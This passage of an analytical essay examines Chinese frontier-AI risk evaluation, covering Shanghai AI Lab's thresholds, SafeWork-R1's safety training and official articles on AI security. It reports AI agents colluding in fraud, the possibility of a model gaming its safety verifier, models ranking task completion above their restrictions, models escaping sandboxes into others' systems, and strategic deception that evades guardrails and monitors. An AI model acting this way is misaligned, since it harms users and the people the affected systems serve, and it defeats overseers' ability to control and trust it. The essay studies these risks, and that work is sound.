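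Such an average lets refusals make up for dangerous knowledge. A model that got 80% on all three knowledge tests but refused every harmful request would score 52 and remain green. Without its refusals, it would score 12. The green rating may be reasonable for a chatbot whose developer controls access to it, but Tse and colleagues point out that a small number of harmful training examples can undo the safety training of an open-weight model.

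Shanghai AI Lab concluded from these tests only that it could not rule out the yellow zone for most models. Multiple-choice questions are not much like the problems a weapon-maker would face, and earlier studies had found that models which did well on them gave people no significant advantage over an internet search. But the researchers did not try very hard to draw out the models' full abilities, so a determined attacker might get more from them.

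To test for collusion, the researchers simulated a social network with 100 ordinary users and ten fraudsters, all played by AI models. Fraudsters running on DeepSeek-R1 took money from 41% of the users when they could coordinate, compared with 17% when they could not. The Laboratory declined to set a threshold for collusion because the harm depends on people and institutions as well as the model. This seems right, although it leaves developers without guidance on the area where DeepSeek-R1 stood out most.

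### Persuasion: from the threat to the zone

The researchers first considered a case in which a person instructs a model to change other people's opinions, for example in a political campaign or an advertisement. The model would need to argue well, show empathy, flatter and write replies that are hard to distinguish from a person's.

To test this, they recruited 8,913 people and asked each to discuss three of nine topics, including nuclear power, self-driving cars and the use of AI in criminal sentencing. Participants first rated, from 1 to 10, how much they agreed with a statement. A model then tried to move them towards the opposite view while posing as a neutral helper, and after more than five turns of conversation they rated the statement again. The researchers counted a shift of even one point in the intended direction as a success.

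They repeated the experiment with o4-mini in place of the human participants. The table shows how often nine models succeeded with each audience.

| Model | Success with people | Success with o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 63.1% | 93.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58.3% | 88.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.4% | 85.6% |
| o4-mini | 54.3% | 54.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.1% | 87.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 47.2% | 61.8% |
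| Mistral Small 3.1 | 47.2% | 66.4% |
| GPT-4o | 43.5% | 89.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 41.1% | 49.1% |

After seeing the results, the researchers recommended a yellow line at a safety score of 0.4, which here means a success rate of 60%. Only Claude Sonnet 4 crossed it in tests with people. There were roughly 26,700 conversations. If each model had an equal share, chance would shift its rate by only about two points either way, so Claude Sonnet 4's rate above 60% is probably not luck. The choice of line affects the result more than chance does, since three models would have been yellow at 55% and none at 65%.

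The Laboratory's statement that most models are in the yellow zone depends on the experiments with an AI audience. Yet the researchers found that AI models were easier to persuade than people, with average success rates of 76% for models and 51% for people, and warned against using models as direct substitutes for people. Because the same 60% threshold applies to both audiences, a yellow result is much more likely when the audience is an AI model.

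The scale problem that affects the 45° line also affects another experiment, in which o4-mini voted for or against ballot proposals. The researchers adjusted the safety score in this experiment for a baseline success rate of 50%, so a score of 0.4 corresponds to a success rate of 80%, because (1 − 0.8) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. Of the 23 versions and settings of the models they tested, 20 had success rates above 60%, but only 9 had rates above 80%.

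The results with human participants also have weaknesses. The experiment had no comparison group that discussed the topics with a model not trying to persuade them. People who give an extreme rating also tend to give a milder one when asked again, and the experiment would count that change as persuasion. The difference between the two models is more informative because both faced the same kind of audience. Claude Sonnet 4 moved about 63% of people in the intended direction and 15% the other way, while Qwen 2.5 72B moved 41% and 28%, so Claude Sonnet 4 was very likely the more persuasive.

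For a model near or above the yellow line, the Laboratory recommended a targeted safety review, stricter training and limits on particular uses before further deployment. Its red line for persuasion is severe or autonomous manipulation of the public on a mass scale. The researchers acknowledged that a single short conversation cannot show whether a model could do that. The finding that no model crossed a red line is therefore almost no evidence of safety on persuasion, because the test could not have detected a crossing.

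### The 2026 update

Version 1.5 of the report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), appeared in February 2026. The team tested 13 newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2. They updated five areas but left out collusion and the biological and chemical tests. It is unfortunate that they left out the biological and chemical tests, because the Laboratory's earlier results were least clear there.

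The Laboratory's researchers added 17 more complex scenarios to the cyber-attack test. On the CyBench puzzles, models solved easy and moderate tasks quickly but consistently failed those that required long plans, and they rarely recovered from a mistake. In the 2026 persuasion tests, which again used AI models as the audience, the newer reasoning models were more persuasive than their predecessors. A new training method reduced shifts in the audience models' opinions by as much as 62% without harming their general ability, but the tests do not show how far it would protect people.

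Other findings show how a model can go wrong after its initial training. Models became dishonest in unrelated subjects when only 1–5% of their further training data was bad. Agents that accumulated memories and tools as they worked sometimes picked up unsafe habits, and reminders to behave safely gave only superficial protection. Developers could act on these findings, but the findings are harder to express as zones, and the summary table in version 1.5 no longer has the column that assigned zones in 2025.

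### Who set the lines, and whether they have stopped anything

The Laboratory's researchers chose the thresholds in the technical report and called them preliminary. They based some on the performance of human experts, as in biology, and others on round numbers, such as the 80% refusal rate. They said proper thresholds would need a more thorough study of the threats. Chinese regulators don't have to accept these thresholds, and a model can fall in the yellow zone without breaking any rule.

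The Laboratory is a more independent tester of most of these models than their developers would be. It also builds large models, but none of them were among the 18 models it tested in 2025 or the 13 it tested in 2026. Including them would have shown whether the Laboratory holds its own models to the same standard.

Outsiders can repeat much of the work. Many of the question sets are public, as are the two main evaluation programs, one of which comes from Britain's AI Security Institute. Shanghai AI Lab has since released DeepSafe, a toolkit with more than 25 datasets, including benchmarks from the lab's own framework. Anyone with enough computing power can download the open-weight models and run the same tests. Proprietary models are harder to check because their developers can change them or add hidden filters. Few groups could afford to repeat the experiment with almost 9,000 people.

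Both technical reports cover models that were already available when the researchers tested them, so the results came too late to delay those releases. The Laboratory and Concordia recommend testing for extreme risks before release, but neither has the power to make another developer run the tests. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, an article from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, wrongly describes them as requiring such tests.

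The closest case to a delayed release is GLM-5.3, a model from Z.AI, the company formerly called Zhipu. In August 2026 Z.AI cited the model's potential for both civilian and harmful use and first gave it only to vetted security partners. It then opened access more widely and published the weights after completing its safety evaluations. A developer would be expected to treat a yellow-zone model this way. But Z.AI made the decision itself, and the case does not show that a result from the Laboratory delayed a release. The account comes from Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.AI.

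The original framework's usual advice for the yellow zone is to use identity checks, filters and monitoring, which work only while the developer controls access to the model. After the developer publishes the weights, it cannot withdraw them or see what people do with them. The weights of 13 of the 18 models tested in 2025 were already public, so the advice came after their developers had given up most of the means to follow it.

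Tse and colleagues therefore proposed stricter conditions for open-weight models. A green model would have to remain acceptably safe even after someone had deliberately removed its safeguards, and developers would test for that before release. They would release a yellow model in stages or only to approved users, and suspend the release of a red one. The proposed thresholds also depend on how well a society can absorb the harm, so better defences against cyberattacks could justify releasing a more capable model. The proposal gives no numbers. The 2025 green results are now dated. In August 2026 Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported that Concordia's separate monitoring of released models had found several that crossed a key threshold.

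### The thresholds of Western laboratories

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also use thresholds to decide when a model needs more protection. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (July 2026) compares Anthropic's 2026 policy with the other two companies' 2025 policies and finds that their thresholds differ considerably in scope and precision. The main companies track three risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons and the automation of AI research. The Laboratory's seven areas include these as well as persuasion, self-replication and collusion. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) also includes loss of control and harmful manipulation among its four main risks, so the gap is not simply between China and the West.

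Western companies' thresholds generally measure dangerous capability, as METR had proposed in 2023. The Laboratory's yellow lines measure different things in different areas. The persuasion line measures how often a model succeeds, and the chemistry line combines knowledge with willingness to refuse. A company that controls access to its model benefits from measuring capability and safeguards separately, because it can then judge whether the safeguards are strong enough for the capability. It cannot judge this from the chemistry score, which combines both in one number.

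One advantage of the Laboratory's numbers is that outsiders can check and dispute them. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* recommends that Western companies also move towards numbers, turning their verbal thresholds into quantitative minimum standards that an auditor could verify. The companies also disagree about what to compare a model with. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) criticises developers for judging added risk against inconsistent baselines, of which human performance is only one. The Laboratory is at least explicit that it uses human experts as its baseline in biology and chemistry, though a model that performs worse than an expert can still help a novice.

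The main practical difference is that Anthropic and OpenAI set thresholds and apply them to their own models, while the Laboratory tests other developers' models. Both companies have acted on their thresholds. Anthropic used stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because of the model's biological capabilities, and OpenAI classified ChatGPT Agent as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry. The Laboratory cited both decisions in its 2025 report as signs of how fast the risks were changing. Companies have a commercial reason to judge their own models leniently, but they can also withhold them. The Laboratory has less reason to be lenient, but it cannot stop other developers from releasing their models.

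## Zhou Bowen's 2026 article: build safety in from the start

The Laboratory's risk tests begin after a developer has finished its model. Zhou Bowen thinks companies' own safety work also starts too late, because they build their models first and add guardrails later. In an article for *China Cyberspace*, the regulator's magazine, he argued that China needs to stop treating AI safety as an afterthought, according to Trivium China's *Policy advisor criticizes AI safety practices* (2026), a news brief of 5 June.

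Zhou had held this view since at least July 2024. In the speech that introduced the AI-45° Law that month, he called for safety to be part of AI's "DNA" and, as Xinhua Silk Road reported, a core design principle throughout development.

Zeng (2026), in *China's AI initiative focuses on openness, risk management*, described the Chinese system more favourably than Zhou did. Zeng wrote that Chinese guidelines cover research, training, deployment and use, and so ensure that safety standards "are not afterthoughts". Both may be right, because Zeng was describing the rules and Zhou was describing companies' habits, which the rules may not have changed yet.

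In July 2026 Zhou told reporters that AI is risky in two ways. As a tool, it can attack computer networks, though the same skill can repair their flaws. He also called it a "cognitive subject", something that thinks for itself, and compared it to a tiger cub that looks adorable but may turn on people when it grows up. This second risk helps explain why he distrusts guardrails added late. A company can limit who uses a dangerous tool, but if the danger comes from the model itself, much depends on what the model has learned to do.

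In the same interview, which Fan and Jiang reported, Zhou recalled that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had once expected radiologists to lose their jobs within five years and recently admitted he was wrong. Zhou concluded that governance is necessary because even leading experts misjudge how technology and society interact. Such misjudgments are also a problem for his own proposal, because developers can build in protection only against dangers they foresee.

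### Where developers can put safeguards

Developers usually train a large model in two phases. In pre-training, the model learns from an enormous collection of text and often images. In post-training, developers shape its behaviour with examples and rewards. The guardrails that Zhou criticises come after both phases. A typical one is a filter, a separate program that checks the user's request or the model's answer and blocks anything it classifies as harmful.

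A filter may block a chatbot user's question about how to make a nerve agent, but the model behind it has not changed and might answer anyone who reaches it directly. Safety training changes the model's parameters so that the model itself is likely to refuse. Developers can also remove dangerous material from the data before pre-training so that the model never learns it. Sören Mindermann, a researcher at Cambridge, recommended this for the most dangerous knowledge about pandemics, because it is hard to make a model "forget" such knowledge later. He spoke at a forum that the Laboratory organised in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, which Long and Wang (2026) covered for Science and Technology Daily in *中外学者共议AI能力边界与安全底线*.

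A company can update a filter quickly, without retraining the model, and can add one to a model that somebody else built. However, anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the filter. Safety training stays in the weights, though further training can undo it. Removing data is harder to reverse, but it also removes knowledge that vaccine researchers might need.

At the same forum, Gao Xinbo, the president of Xidian University, said that patches and external guardrails no longer work. He argued that once a model can reason, plan and use tools, it can understand the blind spots in its protection, get around them precisely and deceive people strategically. Gao's objection to filters is more specific than Zhou's, but it also applies to safety training. A model capable of strategic deception could behave well during training because it recognises that it is being trained, and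 its developers would mistakenly think they had built safety in.

Xiong Hui, of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (Guangzhou), set out a more ambitious goal. He wanted outside rules and penalties to make AI not dare to do harm, its mathematical design to make it unable to, and values that match people's to make it not want to. He said most current work concerns rules and penalties, and the field is still very far from achieving the other two aims.

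### SafeWork-R1: safety training on a finished model

The Laboratory's main demonstration of built-in safety is SafeWork-R1, a model it released in July 2025. It described its aim as making safety a "native capability", but it built the model from Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct, a text-and-image model that Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions. SafeWork-R1 is therefore evidence of what a developer can achieve in post-training, but not of what would happen if a developer planned for safety from the beginning of pre-training, which is the more natural meaning of "from the start".

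The training had four stages:

1. The researchers showed the model worked examples of long, step-by-step reasoning, many of them written by more capable models.
2. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. They worked first on general ability alone, then on safety, values and general ability together.
3. They rewarded shorter reasoning. Reasoning models often think through harmful material before giving a safe answer, so the researchers wanted less of it.
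4. They taught the model to search the web and to say how confident it was in what it found.

Automated judges called verifiers supplied many of the scores. The safety verifier is a smaller model that the researchers trained to sort answers into six classes, including "unsafe" and "unnecessary refusal". Without the second class, a model could earn a good safety score by refusing everything. A verifier for values drew on more than 80,000 examples, and one for knowledge penalised lucky guesses.

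In the second stage, the researchers trained the model for capability before safety. They had observed that a model tends to lose its safety training when developers later train it on complex tasks, and they thought a more capable model would be better at recognising danger. This order makes technical sense, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea of building safety in. If later training weakens safety, a developer has to repeat the safety work after every major upgrade, and a company in a hurry could skip it.

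The table compares the finished model with Alibaba's original. All figures are percentages.

| Measure | Original model | SafeWork-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average on four safety tests | 63.4 | 89.2 |
| Harmless requests accepted (one of the four tests) | 91.2 | 99.2 |
| Harmless responses under attacks lasting several turns | 60.6 | 90.2 |
| Average on five general tests | 61.2 | 68.9 |
| Following explicit instructions | 86.3 | 74.9 |
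| Wrong but confident answers in search tasks | 43 | 8 |

The safety average rose by 25.8 points, or about 41% of its starting value. The Laboratory's headline gain of 46.54% must also be relative to the starting scores, since only one safety test improved by at least that many points. That test, which pairs harmless-looking inputs with answers that would be unsafe, went from 38.2% to 90.5%. SafeWork-R1's safety average was also higher than those of GPT-4.1 (84.1%), Gemini 2.5 Pro (81.6%) and Claude Opus 4 (75.3%), all leading models at the time. SafeWork-R1 accepted more harmless requests than the original model, so its safety gains did not come from refusing more often.

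### Whether the safety was free

The Laboratory concluded that safety and capability can improve together, and that the safety gains did not compromise general ability. If safety training does not reduce capability, a developer can become safer without falling behind its competitors on performance, which makes Zhou's demand much easier for companies and officials to accept.

The general scores went up, but half of the total gain on the five tests came from a set of olympiad-level problems, on which the score rose from 40.4% to 59.9%. Scores on the three tests with the smallest gains rose by an average of 3.4 points.

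SafeWork-R1 scored 11.4 points lower than the original model for following explicit instructions. Shanghai AI Lab described this as "no significant drop", which is hard to accept because the failure rate rose from 13.7% to 25.1%. People use instructions to control a model, so the loss may matter for safety as well as usefulness. SafeWork-R1's score on one part of a test of moral judgement was also lower, at 70.9% compared with 75.7% for the original.

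The claim that safety training did not reduce general ability has a more basic problem. The researchers trained SafeWork-R1 for reasoning and general ability as well as safety, and the reported gains compare it with a model that had received none of this training. Suppose capability training alone would have raised the general average from 61 to 72, and safety training then reduced it to 69. The developer would report a gain of eight points, although safety training had lowered the average by three. To measure this effect, researchers would need to compare SafeWork-R1 with a version that had the same capability training but no safety training.

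For the same reason, nobody can say that safety training caused the fall in instruction-following, which may have come from long reasoning exercises or the preference for shorter answers. The results do show that one developer greatly improved a model's safety while also improving its scores on most general tests. The Laboratory reported similar joint gains when it applied the method to three other models, the largest with 78 billion parameters. This is useful evidence that improving safety need not make a model worse overall, but it does not show that safety training has no drawbacks.

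Safety training also takes time and money. The Laboratory had to collect and label data, train the verifiers and run reinforcement learning on large clusters of chips. A company racing to release a model might object to the delay even if the finished model was just as capable.

### How deep the training goes

SafeWork-R1 may have learned to get good scores from its safety verifier rather than to be safe, because the same verifier helped train the model and then scored its answers in the attack tests. When the researchers read some of the conversations themselves, they found that the answers occasionally contained harmful content that the verifier's scores did not fully reflect. They acknowledged this limitation of the method. The 90.2% in the table may therefore be too high.

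The researchers also looked for signs of safety inside the model by measuring mutual information, a statistic for how much one thing reveals about another, between its internal state at each word and a safe reference answer. GPT-4o wrote the reference answers, and the safety verifier selected the safe ones. Mutual information rose sharply at certain points, often at words such as "remember" and "avoid", and the Laboratory linked these peaks to what it calls safety "aha" moments. The peaks show that the model's internal state at those points carries information about a cautious answer, but they are weak evidence of a "safety mindset" because a model that had only learned the usual wording of safety warnings might produce similar peaks.

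### Safeguards while the model runs

The Laboratory did not rely on training alone. It built a system that guides SafeWork-R1 while it writes an answer. At each step the model proposes four ways to continue, and separate scoring models rate each one for safety, values and knowledge. Another component reads the user's request and decides how much weight each rating should have. The system then picks the continuation with the highest total:

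score = (safety weight × safety) + (values weight × values) + (knowledge weight × knowledge)

For example, the system might give safety a weight of 0.8 for a dangerous question, and values and knowledge 0.1 each. A detailed answer rated 0.2 for safety, 0.5 for values and 0.9 for knowledge would score 0.30. A refusal rated 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 would score 0.83, so the system would choose the refusal. If the question were harmless and knowledge had the weight of 0.8 instead, the same ratings would give the detailed answer 0.79 and the refusal 0.41, so the system would choose the detailed answer.

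On the Laboratory's own set of 1,000 safety prompts, this guidance raised the safety score from 77.1 to 93.8. Accuracy on knowledge questions also rose, from 49.2% to 54.3%. The large safety gain suggests that a run-time safeguard can correct many problems that remain after training, which is hard to reconcile with the view that guardrails are only a poor substitute for proper training.

In November 2026, Dong Yinpeng, chief scientist of Fangcun AI, a Chinese company that tests AI models for safety, made the general case for such safeguards. He told Global Times that developers need external monitoring and protection while a model is running, as well as alignment during training, because AI agents can do harm at any point in a task, not only in their final output. Reinforcement learning can lead a model to strategies its developers did not expect. Such a strategy usually counts as an improvement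 in a setting with clear rules, but in real use it may cross a boundary that people had set. Fangcun had just reported that a DeepSeek model sometimes put finishing a task ahead of its restrictions.

Dong's point applies particularly to SafeWork-R1, because the Laboratory trained it mainly by reinforcement learning. According to Long and Wang, Zhou said in July 2026 that AI's success rate on programming tasks had risen from about 5% to 88% in a year, while the best model still completed only 3% of scientific discovery tasks from start to finish. He attributed the difference to feedback, since a computer can check code in seconds but an experiment may take months. Safety training has a similar difficulty, because a verifier can judge a refusal at once, but the harm from an agent's long series of actions may appear too late to use as a training signal.

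Fangcun has a commercial interest in outside testing, but Dong does not reject Zhou's argument. In a separate interview with Global Times, he said that finding and fixing weaknesses after development was "becoming increasingly inadequate", and that developers need to build in safety from the start. The Laboratory's own researchers have also moved closer to Dong's position. Sun and colleagues wrote in 2025 that safety should be a continuous, adaptive capability rather than a one-time guarantee. Jiang Yugang, a vice-president of Fudan University, told the July forum that people need both moral education and police.

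The two kinds of protection work best together when they miss different harmful answers. In multi-turn attacks, about 10% of SafeWork-R1's responses were still harmful. If a monitor caught 80% of those, about 2% of all responses would be harmful and get through. A monitor trained on the judgements of the same verifier used to train the model would tend to miss the same answers. It might catch only half, leaving about 5%. A developer who accepts Zhou's advice therefore still has good reason to add a monitor that wasn't trained on that verifier's judgements.

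## The state security minister's 2026 article: AI as a danger to political security

Three months after Zhou's article, *China Cyberspace* published another call for more *anquan* in AI, by Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, which oversees China's intelligence services and secret police. His article is titled *全面筑牢人工智能安全屏障 推动人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), roughly "build a strong security barrier for AI and promote its healthy, orderly development". The magazine posted it on WeChat on 13 September and printed it in its eighth issue of the year, according to etnet, a Hong Kong financial news service. The New York Times called it the most detailed and senior account so far of how Beijing sees AI's security risks, in a report that Infobae published in Spanish as *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026).

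### Strategic industry first, then risks

Chen began by describing AI as the main arena of global technological rivalry, then set out eight points from Xi Jinping's statements on the subject. Cowhig (2026) translated the opening into English in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*. The first point is that AI is a strategic industry, which China must build into its national development plans because whoever seizes the opportunities in new sectors will lead. The next is that China should mobilise resources nationwide, rely on itself and concentrate on practical applications, with innovation as the "primary driving force" and security as the "baseline requirement". Chen turned to people's well-being, including education and healthcare, only after these points.

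A baseline is a minimum that need not rise as models become more capable. Under Zhou's 45° line, developers must do more on safety as their models improve. Chen's wording is closer to the usual official position, in which development sets the direction and security limits what may go wrong.

### The six risks

Chen listed the risks in this order:

1. Political security. Hostile forces and people with ulterior motives use deepfakes, AI-written material and automated accounts to produce political rumours cheaply and in bulk. Chen called this public-opinion warfare and cognitive warfare, and said it directly threatens China's political, institutional and ideological security.
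2. Cyberattacks. AI speeds up the search for software flaws and the writing of malicious programs, and it can link several flaws into one route of attack. Attackers need less skill and money than before, which puts China's critical networks at serious risk.
3. Espionage and leaks. Foreign intelligence agencies use AI to collect state data, trade secrets and personal information. Some Chinese users make this worse by putting sensitive material into foreign AI products.
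4. Technological monopoly. Certain countries use trade blacklists, export controls, industry standards and closed-source products to keep advanced technology from others, in the name of national security.
5. Social governance. Opaque algorithms and "poisoned" data may amplify prejudice, misuse of personal information may destroy users' trust, and nobody may know who is responsible for an automated decision. Laws and ethical rules often lag behind.
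6. Warfare. Whoever has the algorithms to perceive, judge and strike most precisely will hold the initiative on the battlefield. Chen's example was the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran, in which AI helped to identify targets and support decisions.

Chen put the political risk first but gave little evidence for it. He wrote that more than 500 million people in China used AI products by June 2026, and that models there processed over 140 trillion tokens, or small pieces of text, a day. That is about 280,000 tokens per user, far more than most people read or write in a day, so much of the traffic probably comes from software rather than conversations. Neither figure measures disinformation, and Chen did not describe any disinformation campaign or say how many people one had deceived. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, gave the Times an example that helps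 explain the fear behind the passage. He said a fake video of Xi making an announcement could spread quickly and cause chaos.

Chen was more specific about cyberattacks, naming two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as marking a new stage in which finding flaws becomes an industrial process and AI systems fight one another. He added that "some countries and organizations" can now find flaws in bulk and complete complex hacking tasks. He described what the models make possible but, as Martin (2026) pointed out in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, did not accuse anyone of having used either model against China.

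The passage on espionage also covers "lobster", the Chinese nickname for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became popular in early 2026. Chen warned that outsiders could use such tools to take remote control of users' devices. He therefore objected to closed foreign systems because China cannot rely on getting them, and to some open ones because they leak information. A system that China builds and supervises itself would avoid both problems.

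### The minister's meaning of *anquan*

Most of the harms on Chen's list come from adversaries: propagandists, hackers, spies, governments that withhold chips or armies with better algorithms. As in his earlier articles for the magazine, he uses *anquan* to mean protection from enemies. In his 2024 article *Fully Implement the Overall National Security Outlook*, Chen reviewed ten years of Xi's national security doctrine, counted Hong Kong's 2020 National Security Law among its achievements, and called for more technological self-reliance and better ways to counter sanctions. Under that doctrine, a political rumour and a shortage of chips can both be security threats, and in the 2026 article Chen extends the same thinking to AI.

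Chen wrote little about accidents and even less about loss of control. The passage on social governance comes closest to these subjects, since an opaque algorithm can do harm even when no enemy is involved, but the harms he had in mind there were prejudice, distrust and disputes over responsibility. None of his six risks is an AI system that its own operators cannot stop. In the passage on war, he discussed the advantage of precise strikes but not what happens when the software picks the wrong target.

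Other officials paid more attention to loss of control in the same fortnight. Global Times' *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack* reports that Wang Lihong, a deputy bureau head at the CAC, listed five security challenges from AI on 1 September. Wang said that some frontier models had broken out of sandboxes, the sealed environments where developers test them, and entered other organisations' live systems without permission. Wang also complained of "technological hegemony" and accused some countries of publishing misleading test reports to discredit foreign models. The hacking ability of the newest models alarmed both Wang and Chen, but Wang worried that a model might use it without anyone's approval, while Chen worried that a foreign power might use it against China.

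The day after Chen's article appeared, the CAC released a new version of its AI governance framework, which includes loss of control among the core risks. The article is therefore weak evidence that the Chinese state ignores the problem, and a minister responsible for counterespionage could be expected to write mostly about spying. But it does suggest that technical regulators are more concerned about loss of control than the more powerful security ministry is.

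### Party leadership and faster research

Chen proposed seven remedies. The first was to uphold the Party's overall leadership, including its control of the internet and of data, according to United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper. He also called for government departments to work together more closely and make AI security part of their security work in other fields. A new supervision platform would monitor risks and give early warning, and the authorities would regularly publish guidance for companies and government offices.

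Chen's fourth remedy was more research, to speed up progress on the basic principles of AI and on chips, development frameworks and application software. Lianhe Zaobao, a Singaporean newspaper, reported that he also called for national and local pools of data and for quicker work on "East Data, West Computing", a network that sends computing work from eastern China to data centres in the west. The remaining remedies were new laws on the research, development, use and oversight of AI, new ways of informing and mobilising the public, and international cooperation. On cooperation, China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) quotes Chen's opposition to "hegemonism and technological barriers" and his wish for open rules and shared results.

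Chen's passage on war explains why a country would want to be ahead in AI, and his proposals for international rules, at least as China Daily reported them, are mainly about access to technology. Some foreign readers still took the article for a call for restraint. TechRadar's *'New arena for strategic rivalry'* presented it as a plea for guardrails to prevent an arms race, but its summary lists only five risks and leaves out the military one.

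Of Chen's remedies, research matters most to the question of pace. If dependence on foreign technology is a security risk, a country that slows its own research becomes less secure. Chen did not mention the calls for a slowdown that Anthropic and OpenAI made around the same time, and there was no sign that the timing was coordinated, according to The Business Times' *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes*. But his argument gives Chinese officials a reason to refuse a slowdown that would leave the United States in the lead. More supervision and security reviews could still delay particular products in China. Chen seems to have accepted such delays for the sake of control, while wanting the underlying technology to advance as fast as possible.

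### Two articles in one magazine

Zhou sees much of the danger in the model and in the habits of the company that makes it, so his remedy, building safety in, is mostly technical. Chen turned to the Party, the security agencies, the law and domestic industry because he sees the danger as coming mostly from adversaries.

An American model that always obeyed its operators and never deceived them would solve much of Zhou's problem, but it could worry Chen more than a faulty one, because a foreign intelligence agency could depend on it. Chen would have little to object to if a Chinese company trained a model on Chinese chips, kept all its data in the country and blocked every political rumour. Yet that model might still have learned to behave well only while its developers were watching. The supervision platform would help only if the people running it looked for deception as well as for foreign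 interference and forbidden content.

Like Chen, Zhou has warned about cyberattacks, saying in July that AI can attack computer networks. A government could adopt both men's remedies, but the two sets would compete for researchers and computing power. A developer could also improve its standing with only one of them, for example by training a chatbot to avoid political subjects, which serves Chen's purpose but not Zhou's.

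### Censorship as safety

China Media Project's criticism of Chinese AI safety dates from 2025, a year before Chen's article, but it applies directly to political content, which he puts first on his list. The project examined a national standard and a set of sample test questions sold as a supplement to it. It found that the questions treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, and academic research or public art as possible terrorism or extremism. Negative foreign opinion of China can count as a national security risk. When the project put a question from the set about Taiwan's democratisation to Zhipu's chatbot, the chatbot replied that no such process existed.

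The project objected to more than translation, arguing that some of what Beijing calls safe is unsafe by the standards of freer societies. It noted that Benjamin Hilton, a writer on AI risk, counts authoritarian control of information among the catastrophes AI could cause. On this view, a model that reliably repeats the Party's position is an example of the danger, however well it performs on a Chinese safety test.

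Chen's terms are broad enough to justify the concern, since he didn't define "political rumours" or "harmful information". They could cover a forged video of a leader declaring war, which any government would want to stop, but also an accurate report that embarrasses officials. Party control of the internet would let the authorities suppress both. A narrower remedy was available, such as marking genuine official recordings so that viewers could check them, but it would not give the Party the same power over true reports.

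The project's wider inference is less well supported. Ten of the seventeen Chinese companies that signed an AI safety pledge in December 2024 also helped write the national standard, which the project took as a sign that "safety" in the pledge also means political security first. But a company in China has little choice about censorship rules, and helping to write them is little evidence of whether it also tests for catastrophic risks. The criticism also doesn't apply to Chen's warnings about infrastructure, which would be just as serious in a country with a free press.

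### Rivalry and the reply to it

Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, saw a message to the US government in the article. American and Chinese officials were expected to discuss AI risks before Xi and President Trump met in Washington on 24 September. According to Infobae, Gao thought Beijing was approaching those talks as a rival, not as a partner in a humanitarian task. He thought the article was also meant to show Chinese companies and foreign competitors that China would not give up political security or control of its data for an international safety agreement.

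The text supports the first part of this well, since Chen placed AI within great-power rivalry from his opening lines. Gao's interpretation that Chen was setting a limit for negotiators is plausible given the date, but Chen also endorsed international cooperation, and a security minister's article does not determine what diplomats may offer.

The best defence of Chen is that the cyber danger is real and Western governments see it too. Shortly before his article came out, a small team in California said it had used AI to build a worm, a self-spreading program, that could have compromised millions of WeChat accounts. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had warned that frontier models could transform cyberattacks and defences within months. A threat report from Anthropic supports Chen's point about skill. It describes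 a Chinese-speaking group that used Claude to find several previously unknown flaws in a major security product. Anthropic identified two people in the group as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. Martin added that reports of software flaws had reached record levels since June, although nobody had yet seen a matching rise in attacks.

Washington also treats AI as a contest for national security. Days before Chen's article, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said of the AI race that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this", according to TechRadar. Trump, asked about a slowdown, said that America was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way. Such statements make Chen's fear of technological dependence look reasonable. Gulf News' *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026) reports that Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University,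 told AFP that China worries about others using "security" as a tool to restrict its development. He also said that both governments were reaching a more realistic and shared understanding of the risks.

Rivals can still share an interest in limits. Jia Zijian, who runs an AI company in Singapore, told AFP that if models learned to crack critical passwords, each country would be exposed to the other's abilities. Both would then have reason to want crisis alerts or shared testing, even if neither trusted the other. This defence of Chen is strongest on cyberattacks and espionage. It does not justify treating unwelcome opinions as a security risk, because American rivalry with China does not make a Chinese citizen's criticism dangerous.

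Chen also omitted China's own hacking. Beijing routinely denies hacking, but researchers in Western governments and companies have attributed many operations to it. Earlier in 2026, Martin's publication reported on leaked technical documents that appear to show a state-backed platform for rehearsing attacks on neighbouring countries' infrastructure, and possibly for training AI to assist. Those neighbours could make almost the same argument as Chen about critical networks, with China as the hostile force.

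## Zeng Yi's interview in People's Daily: go slower towards superintelligence

Chen Yixin wanted China to speed up its research because he saw dependence on foreign technology as a danger. Seven months earlier, Zeng Yi, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, had argued for going more slowly. He was speaking to Peng Fei, a commentator at the Party newspaper, *People's Daily*. China Daily published excerpts in English on 12 February as *Superintelligence development* (2026), subtitled "Better slow than sorry", and ran them in print the next day.

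### Why Zeng would slow down

Zeng described artificial general intelligence as a tool with many uses and roughly human ability. Superintelligence, which would surpass people in every respect, seemed to him more like a living thing, with its own consciousness and thoughts that people often could not follow. Nobody can be sure whether it would be "super-altruistic" or "super-malevolent". Even a small mismatch between its goals and human values could be catastrophic, because its abilities would magnify the error.

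The argument doesn't depend on consciousness, which is its most speculative part. A system that isn't conscious could still do enormous harm by pursuing the wrong goal very competently.

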